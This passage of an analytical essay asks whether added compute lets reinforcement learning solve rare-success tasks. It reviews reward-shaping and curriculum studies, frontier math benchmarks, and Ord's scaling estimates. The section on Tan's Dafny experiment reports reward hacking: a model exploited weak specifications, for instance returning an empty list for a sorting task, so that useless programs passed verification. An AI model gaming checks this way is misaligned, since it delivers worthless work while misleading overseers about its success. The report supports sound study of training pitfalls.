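In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer's command line. A typical task is to search hundreds of revisions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, then fix the fault. An attempt can take more than 300 turns, and the model could rarely finish the harder tasks. A pass/fail reward would have given every unfinished attempt a score of zero.

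The checkers for these tasks run a list of separate tests and report each result. If P is the number of tests passed, the reward is

r = P/20

An attempt that passes 10 of 20 tests on a hard task scores 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task scores 0.1. Yang and colleagues preferred this to rewarding the share of tests passed because their harder tasks have more tests, and each test is meant to represent about the same amount of work. Each attempt is scored only at the end, so the score doesn't show which commands helped. To estimate that, they used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt.

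They report three main runs, with scores from a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks.

| Starting model | Training tasks | Reward | Score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,601 converted from a public set | Pass/fail | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Base model plus supervised learning | 37,484 made by AI | Tests passed | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Base model plus supervised learning | 15,000 selected from AI-made tasks | Tests passed | 49.4% | 64.0% |

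The gap between the pass/fail run and the others may not be due to partial credit alone, because the runs also differed in their tasks, starting model and critic. The critic in the pass/fail run started untrained, and for about half of the recorded steps its predictions made the updates noisier than they would have been without a critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no pair of runs that differ only in the reward. The 64.0% is also the best score among several checkpoints tested on the same 89 tasks. Between steps 20 and 60, the scores stayed between 55% and 57%.

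Another of their runs suggests that partial credit alone isn't enough. With the same 15,000 tasks and reward, but GRPO instead of PPO, the model scored 51.7% at both steps 10 and 20. The PPO run had reached 56.2% by step 10. The choice of algorithm may account for a good part of the gain, though two early checkpoints are weak evidence.

Most of the improvement came on tasks of medium difficulty, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 58% to 78%. The score rose only from 30% to 33% on the benchmark's hard tasks, but from 28.3% to 38.0% on a separate set of 100 hard tasks. Partial credit may therefore still help with hard tasks, but neither result shows that it makes nearly impossible tasks learnable.

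This method adds a finer-grained checker as well as compute. The public task set gave only one result per attempt, so Yang and colleagues could not have given partial credit on it, however many attempts they ran.

### Credit for each step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for each step that resembles an expert's. They cut a worked solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately, and writes the next step. Its reward is a measure of how much of the text matches:

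similarity = 2M/T

M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two versions. If the model writes 80 characters, the expert wrote 120 and 60 of them match, the reward is 2 × 60/200, or 0.6. Even when the model can never finish the problem, some of its attempts at a step will resemble the expert's more than others, so they will earn different rewards, which GRPO can use to train the model.

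They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 difficult questions and averaged its scores across several mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Pass/fail reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Pass/fail, starting near the end of the expert's solution | 26.6 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
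| Similarity of each step, then pass/fail | 28.3 |

The ordering is encouraging, but the differences are small. The paper gives step-by-step training an average of 27.6, but the individual scores it lists average 26.9, which would put the method barely ahead of starting near the end of the solution. The average also counts three competitions twice, once from a single answer per question and once from 32 attempts. On the 32-attempt figures alone, which are less noisy, the pass/fail model averages 23.5, the step-by-step model 23.9, and the model trained with both 24.7. The method also depended on discarding groups whose rewards were nearly the same. Without that filter it scored 24.7, about the same as no training.

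The results on software faults are clearer. When the model was told which files to edit, training raised the share of faults it fixed from 5.8% to 14.8%. An earlier model trained by imitation from the same starting point fixed 8.4%, but the two models were not trained on the same data.

Besides compute, the method needs complete solutions, which here came from stronger AI models (DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for software). The experiment therefore shows a weaker model learning from one that can already do the task, which doesn't help a developer whose best model can't do it. A text-matching reward may also penalize a sound step that the stronger model didn't take.

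Partial credit can come from another network instead. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule-based checker with a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The checker places each answer in a high or low band of scores, and the reward model sets its exact score within that band. Eight rejected answers then get different scores instead of all getting zero.

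On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, this combination scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. These problems are not necessarily hard to solve, however. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the strictest checker that Tao and colleagues tested accepted only 10% of the right answers, and the best one accepted 68%. Some of the gain probably came from giving more credit to right answers that the checker had rejected, which can't happen if a model never produces a right answer. The reward model must then rank wrong answers without the checker's help, and at its most lenient setting it accepted 46% of wrong answers.

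### Chains that grow longer

Motwani and colleagues built long tasks by linking GSM8K problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings in one problem, multiplied by ten, became the price of a wallet in another. The checker graded only the last answer. They trained the model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The other training methods in the table used the same amount of compute.

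| Problems in chain | Before training | Single problems only | All lengths mixed | Chains of five only | Short to long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 12.7% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

The first column can be compared with the earlier calculation, which assumed independent steps. On that assumption, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 69% of pairs and 39% of chains of five, but it solved only 35% of the pairs and 3.6% of the chains. Motwani and colleagues infer that long tasks need additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Unfamiliarity with the format may also explain some of the shortfall.

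The model never trained on chains of six, seven or eight problems. Motwani and colleagues gave it 128 attempts at each chain, and it did much better than both the original model and a model trained only on single problems. This is direct evidence against a general version of Yue and colleagues' claim, although the original model might still have solved the same chains with many thousands of attempts.

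They also prove a theorem that explains why the order matters. In their simplified setting, a task has H steps and training rewards only a completely correct attempt. The strength of the learning signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the pass rate. If a model trains only on the full task, its pass rate shrinks exponentially with H, so the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially. If the model instead masters each length before moving to the next, the number needed grows only in proportion to H.

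To succeed on half of its attempts at a 100-step task, for instance, the model needs to get each step right about 99.3% of the time. As the model approaches that level in the curriculum, it fails at the newest step only about 0.7% of the time, so an update needs roughly 144 attempts to include one failure. A model that is 90% reliable per step and starts on the full task needs about 38,000 attempts for one success. Both attempt counts leave out constant factors. The theorem also shows that rewarding every correct step gives the same scaling as the curriculum, so adding easier tasks can replace a checker that grades each step.

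Its main assumption is that the model has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right once it has the earlier ones right. This doesn't hold in the earlier example, where the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a single step right. A curriculum could help the model reach that step but not get past it.

The poor result for mixed lengths is surprising, because under Huang and colleagues' theory a model can learn from a mixture without anyone scheduling the order. Slow learning would have left the model's accuracy on pairs near its starting value of 35%, but it fell to 13%. Something probably went wrong in that run, which makes it a poor test of the theory.

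The skills partly carried over to other tasks. On propositional logic puzzles, the model's score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the model's score on it rose and fell between stages of the curriculum.

Chaining needs no new human answers, because a simple program can link existing problems. Motwani and colleagues found that if they trained on more tokens, they could use fewer long chains and more short ones without losing accuracy. Extra compute thus made up for the shortage of long chains. But the method builds hard tasks from easy ones that the model can mostly solve. A developer who starts with a hard task has to break it into easier ones, which may take the insight the model lacks.

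Even giving a model a problem already broken into steps may not be enough, since subproblems from GPT-5 barely helped with Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems. Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on easy and learnable problems, and its reasoning on the unlearnable ones didn't improve. Carrying a number from one problem to the next is a much simpler way of combining skills than most mathematics requires.

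### Difficulty that follows the model

A fixed curriculum may move too fast or too slowly for a particular model. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 programs, called environments, that generate problems at any chosen level of difficulty and check the answers. In one, the model sorts a list, and higher levels have longer lists. Each environment starts at its easiest level. When the model gets at least 90% of problems right at the hardest level in use, the environment adds the next level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

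They compared the adaptive version with fixed ranges of difficulty in the sorting and multiplication environments. With a low range, the model came to solve every problem on every attempt, so learning stopped. With a high range, most problems were too hard, and only a small share of the groups of attempts gave a signal to learn from. The adaptive version kept a much larger share of useful problems throughout.

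A developer might find a good fixed range of difficulty for one environment by trial and error, but this is impractical for hundreds. After 400 steps of training across 256 environments, the highest difficulty level in use ranged from 0 to 12. In environments still at level 0, the model hadn't mastered the easiest problems the program could offer.

The experiments also show that more problems of one kind could not replace a greater variety of tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

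ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 0.49 points from 3,600 more GPU-hours on its old problems. When trained on the 400 environments instead, it gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, more than 20 times as much per hour. This is good evidence that a plateau on one set of tasks needn't be the model's limit. The tasks were new as well as adaptive in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty. The comparison across 256 environments isolates that effect by using adaptive and fixed versions of the same environments, and the adaptive versions gave better results.

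Besides supplying compute, Zeng and colleagues designed each environment by hand, including a scale of difficulty on which every easier problem is part of a harder one. The scale is obvious for sorting, but somebody would have to work out what the easier versions are for an open problem in mathematics or a large software project.

### Letting the model read the checker's messages

Many checkers report more than a pass or a fail. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. When the check fails, the software reports errors. In Tan's multi-turn training, the model reads these errors and revises its program several times before the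 attempt ends.

Revision can raise the pass rate a lot. If a first draft passes 2% of the time and each revision repairs a failed program 10% of the time, a model allowed four revisions succeeds in about 36% of attempts. A task that gave almost no learning signal then gives a strong one. This assumes that the model can use the error messages. When a proof needs an unusual idea, an error message may show only that the idea is missing.

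In Tan's experiment, multi-turn training raised the share of programs that passed from 9.7% to 31.1%. This increase alone doesn't show how much came from the messages and how much from training in general.

An earlier run without revisions had seemed far more successful, rising from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof even though it is useless. Even an exact proof checker can therefore reward the wrong programs when the specification is weak. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks before the multi-turn run.

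The messages themselves cost almost nothing extra, since the checker produces them anyway. The main addition besides compute was cleaner tasks.

Tan also tried a related approach without any training. A program split a proof in the language Lean into smaller goals, and an AI model worked on each and repaired its errors. This raised the model's pass rate on a small pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. On a larger set, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results remained weak on proofs from a real cryptography library. Proofs found this way could in principle serve as training material, giving a model successes on tasks that it can't yet solve in one go.

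### Can AI models supply the help?

Defenders of the compute argument can accept that better tasks and checkers were essential in these experiments but reply that AI models can increasingly make them. If so, developers can use compute to produce them, and the broad reading of "compute alone" still holds.

T1 is the best example. An automated process took a working task, added steps to its solution, and rewrote the tests and instructions to match. It kept the new task only if the solution passed the tests in a fresh environment. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then audited the new tasks for problems such as requirements missing from the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't seem to have been much better at the work than the model being trained. On the set of 100 hard command-line tasks, the finished T1 model scored 38% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 36%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on a benchmark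 of longer tasks.

The audit's main pass accepted 5,902 of 15,000 AI-made tasks, classed 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847, and many then needed new instructions. But the repairs may not have mattered much. After 70 steps, the model trained on the selected tasks scored 61.8% and the one trained on the larger, unfiltered set scored 59.9%, a difference of less than two tasks out of 89. Flawed tasks may be tolerable if there are enough good ones among them.

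Zeng and colleagues are less optimistic. When they tried using leading AI models to design environments, they found it difficult to keep quality high without human help. The models wrote ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators and checkers that handled unusual answers badly. They were especially weak at designing problems that are much easier to check than to solve, the kind that matters most here. These trials were preliminary, and newer models may do better.

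The studies also differ in what the helper must be able to do. Deng and colleagues needed a model that could already solve the problems. T1's process and Motwani and colleagues' chains avoid this requirement by extending tasks with known solutions. Some of Zeng and colleagues' environments go further by starting from the answer. A program can write down a function, calculate its derivative, and have the model recover the original function. The program never has to solve the problem itself, so it could pose problems too hard for any existing model.

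That is a strong point for the compute side, but it applies only where someone can construct a problem from its answer. Nobody can do this for a particular open conjecture, because its proof isn't known. A model would have to learn from constructed problems, and the skill would have to carry over to the conjecture. Chen and colleagues' results show that it sometimes doesn't carry over, even between problems that look nearly identical to a person.

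### A better starting model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether mid-training can improve how a model represents difficult problems before reinforcement learning begins. They compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made by training Llama on another 20 billion tokens of selected text.

For each model, the researchers took 500 hard mathematics problems, picked out the ones that the model found difficult, and measured how similar the gradients from those problems were to the gradients from the full set. Similarity was consistently higher for both OctoThinker models than for the original Llama, which suggests that practice on other problems would help them more with the difficult ones.

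Chen and colleagues measured only gradient similarity. They did not train the three models with reinforcement learning and count how many difficult problems each one learned. If low similarity is only a symptom of what makes a problem unlearnable, raising it may not make the problem learnable. If each model had its own set of difficult problems, as their description suggests, differences in similarity could also come from the problems as well as the models.

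The amount of compute needed for mid-training is at least manageable. By Beliaev's count of operations, mid-training on 20 billion tokens uses about as much compute as generating and learning from 1.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. On a task with a pass rate of one in a billion, that many attempts would almost certainly produce no success, so mid-training could be a far better use of the compute even if it improves the starting model only modestly. Choosing the text is harder. Chen and colleagues leave open which data work best, and if the useful text consists of expert solutions that don't exist yet, a developer can't use compute to produce it until some model is able to write it.

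## Observations of leading models on easily checked tasks

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models, usually on school or competition mathematics. Leading AI companies train much larger models with far more compute, so their results on hard, checkable tasks are the closest thing to a test of what very large amounts of compute can do. But the companies publish little about how they trained these models, so outsiders can often see that a task has become learnable without being able to tell why.

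### Hard benchmarks fell quickly

People who think more compute is enough can point to tests that went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in about a year. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the hardest problems would take a specialist several days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so checking the answer takes almost no effort.

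| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the launch score and Astra's score in September 2026. Astra's 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Between those two scores, models solved new problems and also answered old ones more reliably. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before.

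Scores on the original and corrected sets are not directly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. If every error caused the checker to reject the right answer, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original set. The corrections therefore probably account for part of the jump from 38% to 75%, but they do not explain the later rise from 75% to 97.6%.

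OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with solutions. But according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI couldn't see and only 25% of those it could, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. Anthropic has no such access, and its models improved just as dramatically. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026.

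Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, although people find it much easier. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles, like small video games without instructions. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-3* that a player has to explore and work out the goal. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its standard harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its moves.

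OpenAI advertises 99.9% on the same test, but with a different harness that includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation published both scores on the same day, for the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the surrounding software and not from further training. Harnesses can matter even more on a puzzle that their designers know in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known environment with a hand-built harness, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while every model scored below 1% on the official test. The fair comparison is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which is still remarkable.

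These results are strong evidence against the idea that leading models will keep failing tasks they nearly always fail now. They are weaker evidence about "compute alone" in the narrow sense, where only the number of attempts grows. Epoch AI has some evidence on that from the easier tiers of FrontierMath, where it pooled many runs of several models and counted the problems that only one model had solved. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 added just one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14 in 16 runs, which Epoch AI attributes to its ability to search the web.

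Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers, so a better model seems to have achieved what repeated attempts with older ones could not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers needed correction or removal. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong however many times a model tries, so errors in the key may explain part of the apparent limit. The older models were also not trained between attempts, and training on the successes might have made some of the remaining problems solvable.

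### Months of software work

Benchmark problems are short compared with most professional work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. He estimated that AI systems could now do about half of the tasks that were easy and cheap to check and required few new ideas, if the systems could spend about as much as the human work would cost.

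Greenblatt compares this with the standard task suite of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. He estimates that the horizon for his easily checked tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He had previously expected about four times. He thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter, perhaps hours or days.

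Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps both in training and at run time. In training, a company can reward the model for passing checks and use the same checks to compare training methods. At run time, the model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. As in the earlier 300-step example, a long task takes far less work when mistakes are caught along the way. Greenblatt therefore expects that once a model is good enough at recovering from mistakes, each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last.

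He suspects that the run-time benefit is larger. In his view, performance drops a lot between tasks that a model can check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check, and much less between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, much of his evidence concerns what a trained model can achieve by searching with tests, rather than what further training can teach it. But a model has to learn to write good tests and act on their results, and it may well learn this through RLVR. Models also improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, which complicates the ranking because a program can easily score the task but the player has to discover the goal.

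Greenblatt gave an AI system two software projects that he thought would take a person three to 30 years. The system completed what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, its software matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects and fell short in others, with bugs and missing features. The code was low quality. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance beforehand and sometimes had to remind the system of its priorities or tell it to continue.

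The results were much weaker on an AI research task that involved improving something experts had already optimized well. The system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. Checking was just as easy as in the software projects, so easy checking wasn't enough to produce strong results. Greenblatt also says that algorithm-heavy software and programs that run on many machines at once are harder to build by gradual improvement. He thinks that judgment about such choices is improving much more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks.

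These are one careful user's estimates. Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, so nobody else can repeat them or check his figures for human time. He also found AI systems especially good at making replacements for existing software. An existing program provides unlimited test cases, because its output shows what the replacement should produce. Its designers have also already come up with the ideas the replacement needs.

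One reply is that such tasks are easy to divide as well as to check. A year of work may consist of about 250 one-day jobs, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. If tests can catch a failure in each job, a model that is good at one-day jobs can eventually finish them all. Such a project is long, but it isn't hard in the way that a year of indivisible thought would be. On this view, the 20-fold gap reflects how easily software divides into parts at least as much as how easily it can be checked.

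Greenblatt accepts much of this. He attributes most of the gap to the kinds of task involved, including how well they suit step-by-step improvement, and observes that a lot of software consists of many things that need doing. The achievement still matters because the AI system mostly had to find the divisions itself. But a developer can't infer from this result that a model could find a proof that depends on one idea, even if that proof would also take a specialist a year.

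### Open problems on a fixed budget

Proofs of open conjectures are a better test of that case. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in the language Lean, and software checks the proof almost without error. Nobody knew any of the answers, so models couldn't have memorized them.

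Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so doing well on very hard problems with known answers didn't carry over to these conjectures.

Astra's actual limit was higher than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they metered its spending at another model's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. Its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, nearly twice the intended budget. The extra budget allowed Astra to solve a third conjecture, for $405, which they left out of the score.

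They then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and altered software. The table covers all its attempts, including the original run.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
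| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | none |

Conjecture 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

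Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run at its intended limit. From the official score, Adamczewski and Bloom calculate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a good journal. The next three solutions cost more, at about $67,000 each if the extra $200,000 is divided among them, although some of that money was spent solving conjectures 74 and 126 again.

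Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five conjectures it solved, and in none of 172 at the 56 others. If those 56 shared a single pass rate, it would very probably be below 1.7%. They surely don't share one, and an individual conjecture might have a much higher rate, since a model with a pass rate of one in five fails three times in a row about half the time. But the sharp divide between solved and unsolved conjectures fits the theoretical expectation that pass rates for hard tasks are spread over many orders of magnitude. A few failures per conjecture aren't enough to distinguish a pass rate of 1% from one in a million. At $500 an attempt, the first would mean spending $50,000 per solution, which a company can easily afford, and the second would mean spending $500 million.

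By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, which *The Next Web* attributed to an unreleased OpenAI model. Within about two months, others had therefore solved twelve problems that remained unsolved after the attempts with Astra and $220,000 of spending. This is evidence against treating the early failures as a lasting limit. It is less clear what it shows about compute, because OpenAI may have used a better model, many more attempts or both.

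Astra may also be more capable than its failures suggest. Lean makes checking easy only after someone has translated the whole argument into Lean, including any known results it relies on. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its 18-page written proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked an important theorem. Some attempts may have run out of money during the translation, and in those cases more compute would help even if the model had no new ideas.

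A test on a fixed list of problems counts every failure, but company announcements usually don't. In August 2026, OpenAI presented solutions by its Astra model to ten open math problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems unsuccessfully, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many or what the failures cost. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* adds that older models could solve at least one of the ten once people knew which problems to try. Without the total number of problems tried, readers can't calculate Astra's pass rate, which would be 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems and 0.5% if it tried 2,000.

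Success rates have been low where others have counted the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system tried all 353 Erdős problem statements then in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cited a database of attempts with a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier problems. Those rates are already old, and Bloom deliberately chose a harder set of problems, so the results don't form a trend.

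### Heavy spending on one problem

A company that cares about one problem can spend far more than $300 on it. AlphaEvolve, the Google search system that Wei uses as his main example, shows that this can produce better candidate solutions even if the language model that proposes them stays the same.

On the hexagon puzzle, extra compute produces a series of small improvements, so the search doesn't have to find the best arrangement in one step. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that compute can solve a checkable problem with a continuous reward, but poor evidence about problems where anything short of success scores zero.

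Suitable problems are also scarce in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. Even when an object would settle the question, it may not exist. Another benchmark asks for such objects, and its creators estimate that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. A search on one of those problems would fail however much compute it used, and the failure would not show whether the object was rare or did not exist.

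Lean widens the range of problems to which a company can apply heavy search, but it returns only a pass/fail verdict on the complete proof. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. It reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The route may have mattered as much as the budget, since knowing which route to try could raise the pass rate enormously. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and a colleague were already following with AI tools.

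The colleague was Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. On 20 November 2026, he published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. The proof was about 17 million lines long. In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had also verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

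Few people expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Sceptics about compute have often cited famous conjectures as tasks that are trivial to check but hopeless to learn. These examples are much less convincing now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved and, by the count in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), dozens of other open problems have been solved in a few months.

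But the proof doesn't show that compute alone was enough. By Alpöge's account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The project also built on the work of many earlier mathematicians. If an expert's choice of approach raises the pass rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred, that helps as much as multiplying the compute by ten million. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the factor for this project, because no one has published how many approaches failed or how much compute they used.

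### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

Successes on particular problems don't show how performance changes as a company adds training compute, so Toby Ord looked at charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plots o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used in reinforcement learning. Another plots the score against the compute used to answer, which grows as the model writes longer reasoning.

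OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic and each covers a factor of about 100. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from the plots that 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute therefore takes about a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

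A later chart, for OpenAI's o3, supports Ord's 10,000-fold estimate. Ord reads it as showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. A straight line through those scores gives a factor of about 7,000 for the climb from 20% to 80%, and a line through the rounded o1 scores gives about 4,000. Ord's estimate is a little high by this method, but reasonably close given that the charts have no numbers.

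Ord argues that companies could accept such poor returns only while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had reached this level by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord concluded that companies would soon be unable to keep scaling up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total compute.

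Ord's division of credit between training and answering may give training too little credit, because reinforcement learning taught these models to use long reasoning. Suppose a model scores 20% before training. Afterwards it scores 30% with answers of the same length and 70% with answers 30 times longer. Ord's method would credit 10 points to training and 40 to longer answers, but the longer answers might have been useless without the training. Ord acknowledges that training unlocked the ability to use long reasoning. His accounting makes sense for someone who pays for every answer, but a developer asking whether training makes a task learnable should count the whole 50-point gain.

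The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than the training curves. Ord notes that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which he says is consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much reinforcement learning. But he infers the tenfold increase from the pattern, so it can't also confirm the pattern. OpenAI may also have changed the base model, the tasks and the method. Since a small fix to the method raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the slope of OpenAI's curves may be due more to the method used at the time than to reinforcement learning in general. Ord also suggests that pass/fail rewards scale badly because they carry so little information, but the curves don't provide the evidence needed to support this.

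AI models improved much more in the year after Ord's essay than a reader might have expected from it, and most of the rise on Tier 4 came in that year. Ord's suggestion that the industry may have lost its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence now looks less secure. The progress doesn't refute his claim about the returns to reinforcement-learning compute, because it may have come from elsewhere. Greenblatt, for example, expected a large increase in training compute during 2026 to go mostly into pretraining.

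The curves are also for a test that the model already passed about a quarter to a third of the time at the start. They don't show what happens on a task with a pass rate of one in a million, where the curve might stay flat for a long time before it rises.

### Changes that came together

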